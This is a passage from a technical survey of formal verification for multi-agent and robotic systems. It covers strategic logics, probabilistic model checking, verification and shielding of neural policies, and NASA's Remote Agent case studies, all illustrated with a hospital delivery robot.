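| ATL | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL* | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy Logic, one goal | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy Logic | decidable, non-elementary | undecidable |

ATL has the same complexity as CTL for both model checking and validity checking. The ATL formula (⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ X p ∧ ⟨⟨person⟩⟩ X q) → ⟨⟨robot, person⟩⟩ X (p ∧ q) is valid because the two agents can carry out their separate strategies at the same time.

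ATL* model checking is much harder because it includes LTL synthesis. In a small game where the environment can freely set its inputs and the controller can freely set its outputs, the formula ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ ψ is true exactly when ψ is realisable. For a fixed formula, though, model checking still takes polynomial time in the size of the model.

In Strategy Logic, each switch between "for every strategy" and "there is a strategy" can add another exponential to the complexity of model checking. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) proves that no fixed number of exponentials bounds this complexity for all formulas. Validity is undecidable because formulas can require infinitely many actions, ordered like the natural numbers. Two agents' actions can then serve as the rows and columns of an infinite grid, on which formulas can encode undecidable tiling problems.

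A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning about Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2017), covers the fragment that allows only one temporal goal for each series of strategy quantifiers. In this fragment, reasoning about whole strategies reduces to reasoning about single actions, and satisfiability is no harder than for ATL*. The formula for the hospital's strategy x falls outside the fragment because it combines two goals.

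The polynomial bound for ATL is in the size of an explicit model, which includes one transition for every combination of moves. Twenty robots with two actions each therefore give about a million transitions from each state. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* shows that when the number of agents is not fixed, model checking is complete for Δ₂P or the class above it, Δ₃P, depending on the kind of model. Δ₂P contains the problems that can be solved in polynomial time with an oracle for NP.

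### Strategies for agents that cannot see everything

Because the robot may not see the person, its strategy must be uniform, meaning that the robot takes the same action whenever the situation looks the same to it. The strategy must also work from every state that the group's members consider possible, not just from the actual one.

Memory can help an agent that observes only part of the state. Suppose a person inside always leaves within three steps of the barrier closing, and the robot senses only its own location and the barrier. A robot with memory can close the barrier, wait three steps and drive. A memoryless robot cannot count the steps, because its view at each one is the same, "at the dock, barrier closed", so it must either drive immediately and risk a collision or wait for ever. With full information, memory makes no difference for ATL, because whenever some strategy works, a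 memoryless one does too.

Bulling, Dix and Jamroga explain in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* why the backward algorithm fails when agents have partial information. The algorithm chooses an action for each state separately, but an agent with partial information must take the same action in every state that looks the same to it, even if those states are far apart in the graph. For memoryless strategies, an algorithm can instead guess the whole strategy, remove the transitions that the strategy never uses, and check a CTL formula on what is left.

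Probably no method can avoid this guess. Jamroga and Dix, in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete*, translate propositional satisfiability into a game between a refuter and a verifier. For the formula (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃), the refuter picks a clause. The verifier then picks a variable in that clause, declares it true or false, and wins if this satisfies the clause. A verifier who could see everything would always win, by declaring x₁ true for the first clause and false for the second. But the states in which the verifier has to declare x₁ look the same to the verifier, so a uniform strategy must give the same answer in both, and a winning uniform strategy is therefore a satisfying assignment.

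This makes the problem NP-hard. The full problem is Δ₂P-complete because an algorithm may need the answer to one question about strategies, even if that answer is "no", before it can evaluate the next. Jamroga and Dix had earlier claimed that the problem was also in NP, but their algorithm mishandled negation.

With perfect recall, each agent can base its choice on everything it has observed so far, and the problem becomes undecidable. Alur and colleagues announced this result, relying on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gives a proof in which two agents must simulate a Turing machine while a third picks the branches of the game.

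In their game, all the runs of a given length together encode the machine's tape. Each run stands for one cell or for a gap between two cells. Agent 1 cannot tell the run for a cell from the run for the gap to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell the run for that gap from the run for the next cell. If the machine's head moves right, agent 1 must signal this in the cell's run, and so gives the same signal in the gap's run. Agent 2 must respond in the gap's run, and so takes the same action in the next cell's run. This moves the head one cell to the right, although neither agent can tell where it is. The two agents can keep the game in acceptable states forever exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm for ATL would solve the halting problem.

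For ATL on explicit models, the four kinds of strategy compare as follows:

| Strategies | Full information | Partial information |
|---|---|---|
| memoryless | P-complete | Δ₂P-complete |
| memory of bounded size | P-complete | Δ₂P-complete |
| finite memory, no bound | P-complete | undecidable from three agents |
| perfect recall | P-complete | undecidable |

The two middle entries in the last column come from *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester 2013). They offer a practical compromise, since a real robot has a memory of known size. The undecidability also depends on cooperation. Alur and colleagues show that if every group in the formula has just one member, the problem is EXPTIME-complete even with perfect recall, because an algorithm can track the set of states that agent considers possible.

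### Checking knowledge and strategies with MCMAS

MCMAS is a model checker that Alessio Lomuscio, Franco Raimondi and colleagues have developed since the mid-2000s. It accepts formulas that combine time, knowledge and strategies. For each agent, the user specifies its variables, its actions, which actions it may take in each situation, and how its variables change in response to all agents' actions. A special agent represents the environment. Two states look the same to an agent if all the variables it can observe have the same values in both, so an agent remembers past events only if the user gives it variables to store them in.

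MCMAS computes the reachable states using binary decision diagrams, then evaluates the formula from its innermost subformulas outward. To find where Kₙ out is true under the barrier rule, it starts with the only reachable state where "out" is false, b. It adds every reachable state that the nurse cannot tell apart from b, which is only c, and returns the remaining reachable states, a, d and e. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ it runs the backward rounds described above on whole sets of states.

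In its standard mode, MCMAS lets strategies depend on the whole state. It may therefore report ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F ward as true because of a strategy that uses information the robot does not have. Users can restrict the search to uniform memoryless strategies, but this takes longer because the program has to try different candidate strategies.

The input is a compact description, so the polynomial bound for ATL does not apply. With full information, model checking ATL on compact descriptions is EXPTIME-complete. This agrees with the earlier planning result, because ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F goal is true exactly when the robot has a strong plan.

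### Planning to change what others know

Some goals are about knowledge. For example, a robot may have to make sure that the nurse learns a test result without a visitor finding out that the nurse knows it. In epistemic planning, each situation is a model with several possible states, and each action is a set of possible events, each with a precondition and effects. Some events look the same to some agents. If the robot sends the nurse a private message, "positive" and "negative" are different events for the nurse but look the same to the visitor. After the action, each new state is a pair of an old state and an event that could occur in it. Two pairs look the same to an agent if both their old states and their events look the same to that agent.

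Because of these pairs, the model can grow with every action. With one agent, there are still only finitely many distinct situations, because each is a belief state and n facts allow only finitely many of those. With several agents, beliefs about beliefs can nest to any depth, so there are infinitely many. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists for several agents. A chain of states linked alternately by two agents' uncertainty can serve as the tape of a Turing machine, and actions can carry out the machine's steps.

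Several restrictions make the problem decidable again:

- **One agent.** There are only finitely many situations to search.
- **Public actions.** If everyone sees exactly which event occurs, each old state leads to at most one new state, and the model never grows.
- **Preconditions about facts only.** If no precondition mentions knowledge, the growing models follow a regular pattern that finite automata can represent.
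- **Limited nesting.** If the planner ignores beliefs beyond a fixed depth, finitely many situations remain.

In *Knowing How to Plan*, Li and Wang (2021) avoid the problem differently, by starting from a finite model that already contains every state and action. Their logic adds an operator for "agent i knows how to achieve φ", meaning that i has a plan it knows will work. In their example, a local doctor can scan a patient but cannot interpret the scan, and a specialist elsewhere can interpret it but has no scanner. Neither knows how to cure the patient, but the local doctor knows how to bring about a situation in which the specialist knows how to. Model checking for this logic takes polynomial time. Each plan belongs to one agent and ends before the next begins, so agents never have to coordinate hidden strategies as they do in Dima and Ţiplea's proof.

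### One planning problem, two complexity classes

Haslum and Jonsson proved that conformant planning, where the agent observes nothing, is EXPSPACE-complete. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2016) shows that it is in PSPACE. Both results are correct because they state complexity relative to different inputs.

Yu and colleagues assume an explicit transition system with N states. A belief state then takes N bits to store, so Savitch's method can search for a plan in memory polynomial in N. Haslum and Jonsson start from n variables, which generate N = 2ⁿ states, so the same search needs memory exponential in n. A belief state takes 12 bits for the crossing robot's 12 states, but can take about a million bits for a problem with twenty variables.

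Yu and colleagues also turn the planning problem into model checking. Their example is a spy who needs to reach a safe room but could be at either of two neighbouring places in a corridor. Going right and then up leads to safety from both. In a version of PDL with knowledge, such a plan exists if the following formula is true:

⟨((K can-right)?; right ∪ (K can-up)?; up)*⟩ K safe.

It means that the spy can repeatedly choose actions they know are possible and so reach a point where they know they are safe. Without the last K, the formula could be true because of a sequence that happens to work from the spy's actual position but fails from the other one.

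### Ranking an agent's values

A robot that cannot satisfy all its requirements has to choose which to give up. Some researchers have built such choices into BDI agent languages, in which programs work with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) instead writes each value as an LTL formula on finite runs and sorts the values into ranks. One plan is better than another if, at the highest rank where they differ in the values they satisfy, it satisfies all those the other does and at least one more.

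Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous:

| Plan | Never dangerous | Never annoying | Arrives | Arrives without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask, then move | yes | yes | yes | no |
| horn, then move | yes | no | yes | yes |
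| horn near a theatre, then move | no | no | yes | yes |

Safety ranks above politeness, and a number called the degree of morality determines where the robot's own goals rank. At degree 3 they come last, so the robot asks. At degree 2, which might suit an urgent delivery, they come between safety and politeness, so the robot uses the horn unless it is near a theatre. At degree 1 they would outrank safety, which Grandi and colleagues would not allow for this robot.

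They classify four decision problems:

| Problem | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Can no plan satisfy all the values? | PSPACE-complete |
| Minimal contraction | Can a plan satisfy this subset of the values, but no larger subset that contains it? | PSPACE-complete |
| Non-dominance | Is there a better plan with at most k steps? | PSPACE-complete |
| Comparison | Is one given plan at least as good as another? | in P |

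The first three are hard because they contain STRIPS planning as the special case with a single value. Comparison is easy because an algorithm can simulate both plans and check each formula on the resulting runs. Comparison also gives a short explanation of the choice, such as "the other plan would have been dangerous", because a single rank always decides it.

The ranking is strict, so at degree 3 no delay, however long, can justify annoying one person. Each value is either satisfied or not, so a delay of a minute counts the same as a delay of an hour. The model also assumes a single agent in a known environment where every action has one outcome; for example, the person always moves when asked.

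### Strategies with a guaranteed payoff

Quantities such as delay and energy use must be expressed numerically. *Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) extends ATL* so that a group's strategy must satisfy a temporal formula and also keep one or more long-run average payoffs above given thresholds, as in a mean-payoff game.

In Najib's example, two warehouse robots carry pallets from a left and a right loading bay. A delivery succeeds only if both robots choose the same bay, and other traffic may block the first attempt at each delivery. Each delivery adds 4 points to its bay's score, and each blockage or disagreement takes 1 point from each bay. The robots must keep serving both bays. If they alternate between the bays and traffic blocks them whenever it can, every six steps include one delivery from each bay and two blockages. Each bay then gains 4 − 2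 = 2 points, an average of ⅓ per step, and no strategy can guarantee both bays a higher average.

The robots need memory for this. A memoryless pair makes the same choices every time it returns to the same place, so some traffic patterns can prevent one bay from being served repeatedly. One bit of memory, recording which bay they served last, is enough.

The temporal formula and the payoff must be checked together, because one strategy might serve both bays and another might earn a high average from a single bay, while no strategy does both. Model checking with one payoff is still 2EXPTIME-complete, as for ATL*. The same is true for several payoffs if strategies have finite memory, but the complexity with unlimited memory is open. Finite memory is enough for every threshold strictly below the best possible value, so the difference matters only at that value. The amount of memory needed can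 grow exponentially with the number of digits in the threshold.

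## Chance and learned policies, since 1994

In the specifications so far, the person in the crossing can do anything, including stand there forever. But hospital staff who have watched the crossing for a month can estimate how often people step in and how soon they leave. Probabilistic model checking adds these estimates to the model and computes how likely a requirement is to hold.

### Markov chains and PCTL

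A Markov chain is a transition system in which every transition has a probability, and the probabilities leaving each state add up to 1. The next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that a person outside an open barrier enters with probability 0.2 at each step, and that a person inside leaves with probability 0.5. Under the barrier rule, the five reachable states form this chain:

| State | Successors |
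|---|---|
| a: (dock, out, open) | b with 0.2, c with 0.8 |
| b: (dock, in, closed) | b with 0.5, c with 0.5 |
| c: (dock, out, closed) | d with 1 |
| d: (crossing, out, closed) | e with 1 |
| e: (ward, out, closed) | e with 1 |

The probability of a finite path is the product of its transition probabilities. The path a, c, d, e takes three steps and has probability 0.8, and the path a, b, c, d, e takes four steps and has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. No other path reaches e within four steps, so the robot reaches e within four steps with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

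Without a deadline, the answer comes from linear equations. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching the ward from state s. Then x(c) = x(d) = x(e) = 1, and x(b) = 0.5x(b) + 0.5x(c), so x(b) = 1 and x(a) = 1. The average number of steps to the ward, t(s), satisfies similar equations. Since t(c) = 2, t(b) = 1 + 0.5t(b) + 0.5 × 2, which gives t(b) = 4. From the start, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 steps.

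The earlier check of AF ward, "on all paths the robot reaches the ward", failed on this graph because of the run a, b, b, b, … That run still exists, so AF ward still fails, but the probability of the run's first n visits to b shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The robot therefore reaches the ward with probability 1. The hospital no longer needs to assume G F out, since it holds with probability 1 in this chain.

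Any nonzero chance of leaving would give the same result. The exact value affects only the delay. If people left with probability 0.1, the average delay would be 5 steps. The assumption that everybody can leave matters more. If one in a hundred of the people inside has collapsed, the robot arrives with probability 0.998.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), published in 1994, expresses such requirements. It replaces the A and E of CTL with an operator P that compares a probability with a bound, and it allows deadlines. The barrier rule satisfies P≥1[F ward], P≥0.9[F≤4 ward] and P≥1[G ¬(crossing ∧ in)]. Formulas can be nested, as in P≥1[G P≥0.9[F≤4 ward]], which is false here because the chance of arriving from b within four steps is 0.75. The model checking algorithm labels states as the CTL algorithm does, and solves equations like those above for each P.

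### Choosing actions under uncertainty

A Markov decision process (MDP) gives each state one or more actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. On an MDP, a PCTL formula such as P≥0.9[F ward] requires the bound to hold under every policy, so the algorithm has to compute the lowest probability of reaching the ward under any policy. Planning instead requires a policy that gives the highest probability. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues recall that when the target has no deadline, some memoryless policy achieves the lowest probability and some memoryless policy achieves the highest.

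The highest probabilities satisfy x(s) = max over the actions of the average of x over the action's successors. Linear programming, which optimises a sum subject to linear inequalities, can find them. Give the target the value 1 and every state that cannot reach it the value 0, then look for the smallest numbers that are at least as large as what each action offers. For safe arrival from the start, two of the inequalities are

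- closing the barrier: x(a) ≥ 0.2x(b) + 0.8x(c)
- driving at once: x(a) ≥ 0.8x(f), where f is (crossing, out, open).

Driving at once has the remaining 0.2 probability of ending in a collision, which contributes nothing. For the lowest probabilities, the inequalities are reversed and the program finds the largest numbers that satisfy them. Linear programming takes polynomial time, so PCTL model checking does too when the MDP is given explicitly.

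Forejt and colleagues found that linear programs do not scale to the models people check in practice, but value iteration does. It starts with a value of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, and in each round recomputes every state's value from the values of its successors. After n rounds, a state's value is the highest probability of reaching the target from it within n steps. For the robot's starting state, the values after each of the first five rounds are 0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975.

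The fourth value is higher than the 0.9 that the barrier rule achieves. The strategy that achieves it also closes the barrier and waits, but if the person is still inside with two steps left, the robot drives anyway and has an even chance of a collision. It arrives on time in 95 cases out of 100 and hits somebody in the other five, while the barrier rule is late in ten and hits nobody. A hospital that asks only for the best chance of safe arrival before a deadline will get the strategy that risks a collision, so it should require P≥1[G ¬(crossing ∧ in)] separately.

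### Stopping too early

Value iteration usually does not reach the exact answer, so it needs a stopping rule. It usually stops when no value has changed by more than a threshold in the last round. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, give 10⁻⁶ as the default in most tools and point out that this threshold has no formal relation to the error.

A small change can mean that the values have nearly converged or that they are converging slowly. Suppose a person inside leaves with a probability of one in ten million. Under the barrier rule, the values then change by about 10⁻⁷ in the fourth round, and the algorithm stops at 0.8 although the true probability is 1. Model checkers avoid this particular mistake by first searching the graph for states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1.

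That search does not help when the answer lies in between. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small MDP in which the highest probability is 0.75. PRISM and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers, both returned 0.7248 with the threshold at 10⁻⁶, so they would have wrongly rejected a specification that required at least 0.73. The same error is dangerous when the probability of an accident must stay *below* a bound, because value iteration approaches the true value from below and can make an unsafe system appear safe.

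Interval iteration adds a second calculation that starts from 1 and comes down, and it stops when the two are close. The second calculation can get stuck at 1. If a state lets the robot either stay put or take a 0.8 chance of success, its equation is x = max(x, 0.8). The right answer is 0.8, but 1 also satisfies the equation. The algorithm must therefore first merge such loops into single states. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, it then gives a correct answer after about 300,000 rounds.

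Hartmanns and Kaminski found a check that needs less computation. Their method runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and applies another round of iteration to the guess. If every value falls, the guess is an upper bound. If not, the method continues with a smaller threshold. Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026), in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*, gave the first algorithm with two-sided bounds for parity games with chance.

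Even the corrected methods contained mistakes. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report that the published pseudocode for one method has an omission, though the error shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They also report that an implementation of another method never finishes on some inputs. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove the correctness of interval iteration and of a program that implements it, rounding each number in the safe direction. The program runs about as fast as unverified tools.

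### What the tools handle

Storm builds an explicit model from the user's compact description, solves the equations and can return the best policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a children's board game with about 22,500 states. Forejt and colleagues checked a much larger model, with 1.87 million states, in 14 seconds, but another with only 166,016 states took over three minutes because its probabilities converged slowly. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that handled more than 10¹⁰ states because the models were regular enough to represent as decision diagrams.

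The probabilities in a model usually come from data. If staff saw a person enter in 20 of 100 trials, the true probability could plausibly be between 0.13 and 0.29. Storm can work with such intervals. For the barrier rule, this interval gives a chance of arriving within four steps between about 0.86 and 0.93, and an average arrival time between about 3.3 and 3.6 steps.

### Satisfiability is undecidable

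PCTL lacks the small-model property that CTL has. For example, a PCTL formula can require that, with positive probability, the robot never breaks down although a breakdown always remains possible. No finite Markov chain satisfies this formula, because the chance of a breakdown within some fixed number of steps has a smallest positive value across the chain's states, and a robot that always runs at least this risk eventually breaks down with probability 1. An infinite chain can satisfy the formula if the risk halves at every step.

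Chodil and Kučera (2024) proved in *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* that no algorithm can decide whether a PCTL formula has a finite model. If the number of states is given, the question reduces to statements about real numbers that an algorithm can decide, but there is no computable bound on the number of states. Their formulas simulate a machine with two counters, which can carry out any computation. A pair of probabilities represents each counter's value, and the formula forces the next pair to represent a number one higher or one lower. Changing only two numerical constants in a fixed formula can force its finite models to be arbitrarily large.

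Chodil and Kučera (2025) settled the case where models may also be infinite, in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*. Satisfiability and validity are then even further from decidable, and no proof system can be both sound and complete, even for formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G. If formulas can compare probabilities only with 0 and 1, satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete, as it is for CTL.

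So a hospital can check in polynomial time whether a given robot meets its probabilistic requirements, but no general method can determine whether those requirements conflict. The planning problem of whether an MDP has a policy that satisfies an arbitrary PCTL formula is also undecidable.

### Policies that are neural networks

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The policy is often a neural network that takes the state as a list of numbers and gives each action a score. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). The basic verification question is whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output, for example whether "forward" can get the highest score while a person is within a metre.

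In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete, and Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired gaps in the proof. The problem is in NP because an algorithm can guess which neurons have a positive z. The guess fixes whether each neuron outputs z or 0, so the network becomes linear and linear programming can solve the problem.

To see that it is NP-hard, translate 3-SAT into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

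- Two neurons per variable compute max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x). This equals ½ only if x is exactly 0 or 1.
- One neuron per clause computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s adds up the clause's three members and a negated variable counts as 1 − x. For inputs of 0 and 1, this equals 1 only if the clause is true.

The formula is satisfiable if and only if some input sets every variable output to ½ and every clause output to 1. The network needs only one hidden layer.

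Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on 45 networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when the linear program cannot proceed otherwise, and it settled most of the questions they posed about the networks. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN first compute bounds on every neuron, which often show that most neurons cannot switch between active and inactive. The annual competition for such tools has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but only for small changes to given images.

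These checks cover one decision at a time, but a robot makes thousands in a run, and each affects what it senses next. Three kinds of method cover the whole run.

### Building the chain that a policy induces

If the environment is a finite MDP, a program can start in the initial state, query the network for an action, add the possible successors with their probabilities, and continue until it finds no new states. The result is a Markov chain that Storm or PRISM can check. COOL-MC, which Dennis Gross and colleagues released in 2022, works this way, and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to language model policies.

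Suppose training has produced a network that follows the barrier rule except in b, where it drives although the person is inside. The chain then goes from the start to b with probability 0.2 and from there to a collision with probability 0.5, so the model checker computes a collision probability of 0.1. Testing would soon find this fault too, but it would probably miss one that occurs once in ten million deliveries. Finding the rarer fault takes the model checker no extra work, as long as it handles the stopping rule correctly.

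The program runs the network without analyzing its internals, so NP-completeness is not an obstacle. At a millisecond per decision, a million states take about 17 minutes. The number of reachable states is the limit. The Bluetooth models could exceed 10¹⁰ states because short rules generated them. A trained network's choices rarely follow a short rule, so the program has to list the states one by one, which is why most published checks of trained policies use grid worlds and other small models.

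Edoardo Bacci and David Parker (2022) handled continuously varying positions and speeds by dividing the states into boxes. For each box, an optimiser determines which actions the network might choose, and the result is an MDP with probability intervals. The highest failure probability in this MDP is an upper bound on the real policy's failure probability over a fixed number of steps. The bound may be far too pessimistic if the boxes are large.

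In either case, the guarantee is an exact probability or a bound on one. It applies only to this network in this MDP, so it no longer holds if the network is retrained. It also assumes that the MDP's probabilities are accurate and that the network receives the true state.

### Learning a certificate

A certificate is a function that proves something about all runs but can be checked one step at a time, like an inductive invariant. For the barrier rule, let V be 3.4 in a, 4 in b, 2 in c, 1 in d and 0 in e. From every state except e, the average of V after the next step is exactly 1 lower than its current value. From b, for instance, this average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. Since V cannot fall below 0, the robot reaches the ward with probability 1, and in at most V(a) = 3.4 steps on average.

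With continuous states nobody can write V as a table, so researchers train a second neural network to be V. A verifier then looks for states where the conditions fail, adds them to the training data, and the process repeats until it finds none. In 2023 Đorđe Žikelić, Mathias Lechner and colleagues used such certificates for reaching a target while avoiding danger. To prove a success probability of at least 0.99, V must

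- never be negative;
- be at most 1 in the initial states;
- be at least 100 in the unsafe states;
- fall on average by at least some fixed amount at each step from every state outside the target where V is at most 100.

If V reached 100 with a probability above one in a hundred, its average would rise above 1, which the last condition rules out. V cannot keep falling forever in runs where it stays below 100, so those runs reach the target.

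Proving a success probability of 0.999999 requires V to rise from 1 to a million. The verifier checks a grid of points and uses a bound on V's steepness to cover the gaps, so a steep V needs an extremely fine grid. In 2025, Thom Badings, Wietze Koops and colleagues instead trained the logarithm of V, which only has to rise to about 14, and verified policies at this success probability. In 2024, Udayan Mandal, Guy Katz and colleagues had certified controllers for a simulated spacecraft docking in two dimensions, with two position coordinates and two velocities.

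Those four variables are typical of the systems that certificates can handle. A grid with a hundred points per variable has 10⁸ points for four variables and 10¹² for six. Network size also matters, because the verifier must analyze both the policy and V. If training finds no certificate, the policy may still be safe.

A verified certificate covers every initial state and runs of any length. It relies on the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances being correct and, in most of this work, on the state being known exactly.

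### Shielding

A shield checks a policy's actions before they reach the motors and blocks unsafe ones, so the policy itself needs no verification. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. They compute the shield by solving a safety game against the environment. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the policy selects it. It can also work during training, when the policy still takes random actions.

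The 15 safe state-action pairs that the strong cyclic planning algorithm kept already form a shield for the crossing robot. A robot restricted to them never meets the person in the crossing, whichever actions its network ranks highest. But it may never deliver anything, because the shield always allows it to wait at the dock.

Where every action carries some risk, a strict shield would block everything. Nils Jansen, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues (2020) instead computed each action's probability of staying safe over a limited number of steps and blocked actions that were much worse than the best one available. In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man, this raised the share of games won from 4 to 84 per cent on a small board with one ghost, and from 0 to 35 per cent on a 27 × 25 board with four ghosts. To handle the larger board, they computed the risk from each ghost separately.

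Such a shield reduces the risk of an accident but does not eliminate it. If it allows a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident at each step, the chance of at least one accident over a thousand steps can reach 63 per cent.

The computation a shield requires depends on the environment model, not the network, so a policy with billions of parameters is no harder to shield than a small one. The environment model only has to include the facts that matter for safety. Runtime rules for language-model agents that use tools apply the same idea. But a strict shield is reliable only if its list of what the environment can do is complete. For example, the 15 pairs are no longer safe if people can climb over the barrier.

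### When the camera is wrong

All three methods normally assume that the robot knows which state it is in. Suppose its camera overlooks a person in the crossing once in a hundred looks, independently each time, and never reports a person who is not there. In b, the robot then sometimes believes it is in c and drives. If y is the probability of a collision from b, then

y = 0.99 × 0.5 × y + 0.01 × 0.5,

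so y is about 0.0099, and the robot collides in about one delivery in 500. The shield does not prevent this if it uses the same camera, because it also takes b for c, where driving is safe.

Engineers can add the camera's errors to the model, as this calculation does, but they must then trust that the error rates are right and the errors are independent. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) explicitly assumes independent probabilities for everything the sensors report, which its proof that an agent's decisions form a Markov chain requires. If the robot looks twice before driving and its errors are independent, it overlooks a person both times in one case in 10,000. If a fogged lens causes the errors, both looks fail together, and the robot overlooks the person in one case in 100.

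Verifying the camera's neural network would not remove the problem. A verifier can prove that small changes to the pixels of a given photograph do not change the network's answer, but not that the network recognises every child in a crossing, because nobody has a formula that defines which images show one.

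## Checking agent programs and planners, since 1997

Many deployed agents follow decision rules that people write as ordinary programs, rather than learned policies. A model checker can examine either the program or a model of it.

An early case was Remote Agent, a NASA program that took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in May 1999. It had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a component that diagnosed faults. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe two checks of the executive, one in 1997 and one a few days after it failed in space.

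### Remote Agent before the flight

The executive runs many tasks at once, and their requirements can conflict, as when one task needs a camera on and another needs it off. Each task must therefore use a shared table to lock the conditions it depends on. If a locked condition stops being true, a background process called the daemon must detect this and interrupt the tasks that depend on that condition.

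In April and May 1997 the team modelled this part of the executive for SPIN. The model had 500 lines, compared with about 3,000 in the original LISP program, and included only a few tasks and conditions. The team tested two requirements:

- **Release:** a task gives up all its locks before it ends.
- **Abort:** G(broken → F informed), meaning that whenever a locked condition breaks, the tasks that depend on it eventually learn about it.

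SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took at most 20 seconds. The team found five errors. One violated the release requirement, three violated the abort requirement, and the fifth merely made the program run some code twice. The programmers said that they would probably not have found these errors otherwise. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks, and the verification took about one week.

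One of the abort errors depends on exact timing:

1. The daemon checks the table and finds nothing wrong.
2. It looks at a counter of recent events, sees no new ones and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a condition breaks. This sends a wake-up signal, but the signal has no effect because the daemon is still awake.
4. The daemon goes to sleep, and the tasks don't learn that the condition has broken.

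The team suggested making the test in step 2 and the sleep in step 4 a single uninterruptible action.

All five errors were also in the LISP program. But the team had simplified the program by hand without proving that this preserved every error, so the model could have lacked others.

### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had achieved 70 per cent of its objectives, but its executive had stopped responding. Engineers found the cause that afternoon, and a shorter run that Friday completed the remaining objectives.

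The cause was the same kind of error in a different part of the executive. A task checked for new events, found none and prepared to sleep. Another task sent an event just before the first fell asleep, and then each waited for the other forever. More than 300 hours of system tests had never produced this timing. The 1997 check could not have found the error, because the programmers wrote this code after the check ended.

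Havelund and colleagues then tested whether their methods could find the error over a weekend, without help from the people who had fixed it. Some of the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the others wrote a small Java model of them. Java PathFinder at that time translated Java programs into SPIN's input language, and SPIN found the deadlock in the translated model by Sunday. To keep the model finite, the group let the event counter run only from 0 to 2 before starting again. An abstraction tool later replaced the counters with facts such as "these two counters are equal".

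The weekend's work shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion. It is weaker evidence that a model checker could have found the deadlock by checking the whole executive, because members of the group recognised the pattern from 1997 when they read the code.

### Programs built on beliefs, desires and intentions

To avoid translating agents by hand, researchers turned to languages designed for writing agents. The largest family, BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions), includes AgentSpeak, 3APL, GOAL and Gwendolen. The three terms refer to data structures in the program. Beliefs are a list of statements that the program currently treats as true, though they can be false, unlike knowledge in epistemic logic. Desires are the program's goals, and intentions are the goals for which it has already selected a plan.

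Each plan has a trigger, a guard that the agent's beliefs must satisfy, and a body that lists what to do. The barrier rule for the crossing robot needs four plans, all triggered by the goal of delivering the medicine:

| Guard: the robot believes that | Body |
|---|---|
| it is at the dock and the barrier is open | close the barrier |
| it is at the dock, the barrier is closed and the person is in | wait |
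| it is at the dock, the barrier is closed and the person is out | drive forward |
| it is in the crossing | drive forward |

In each reasoning cycle, the program reads its sensors and messages, updates its beliefs, chooses an event to handle, finds a plan whose guard is true, and carries out the next step of one of its intentions.

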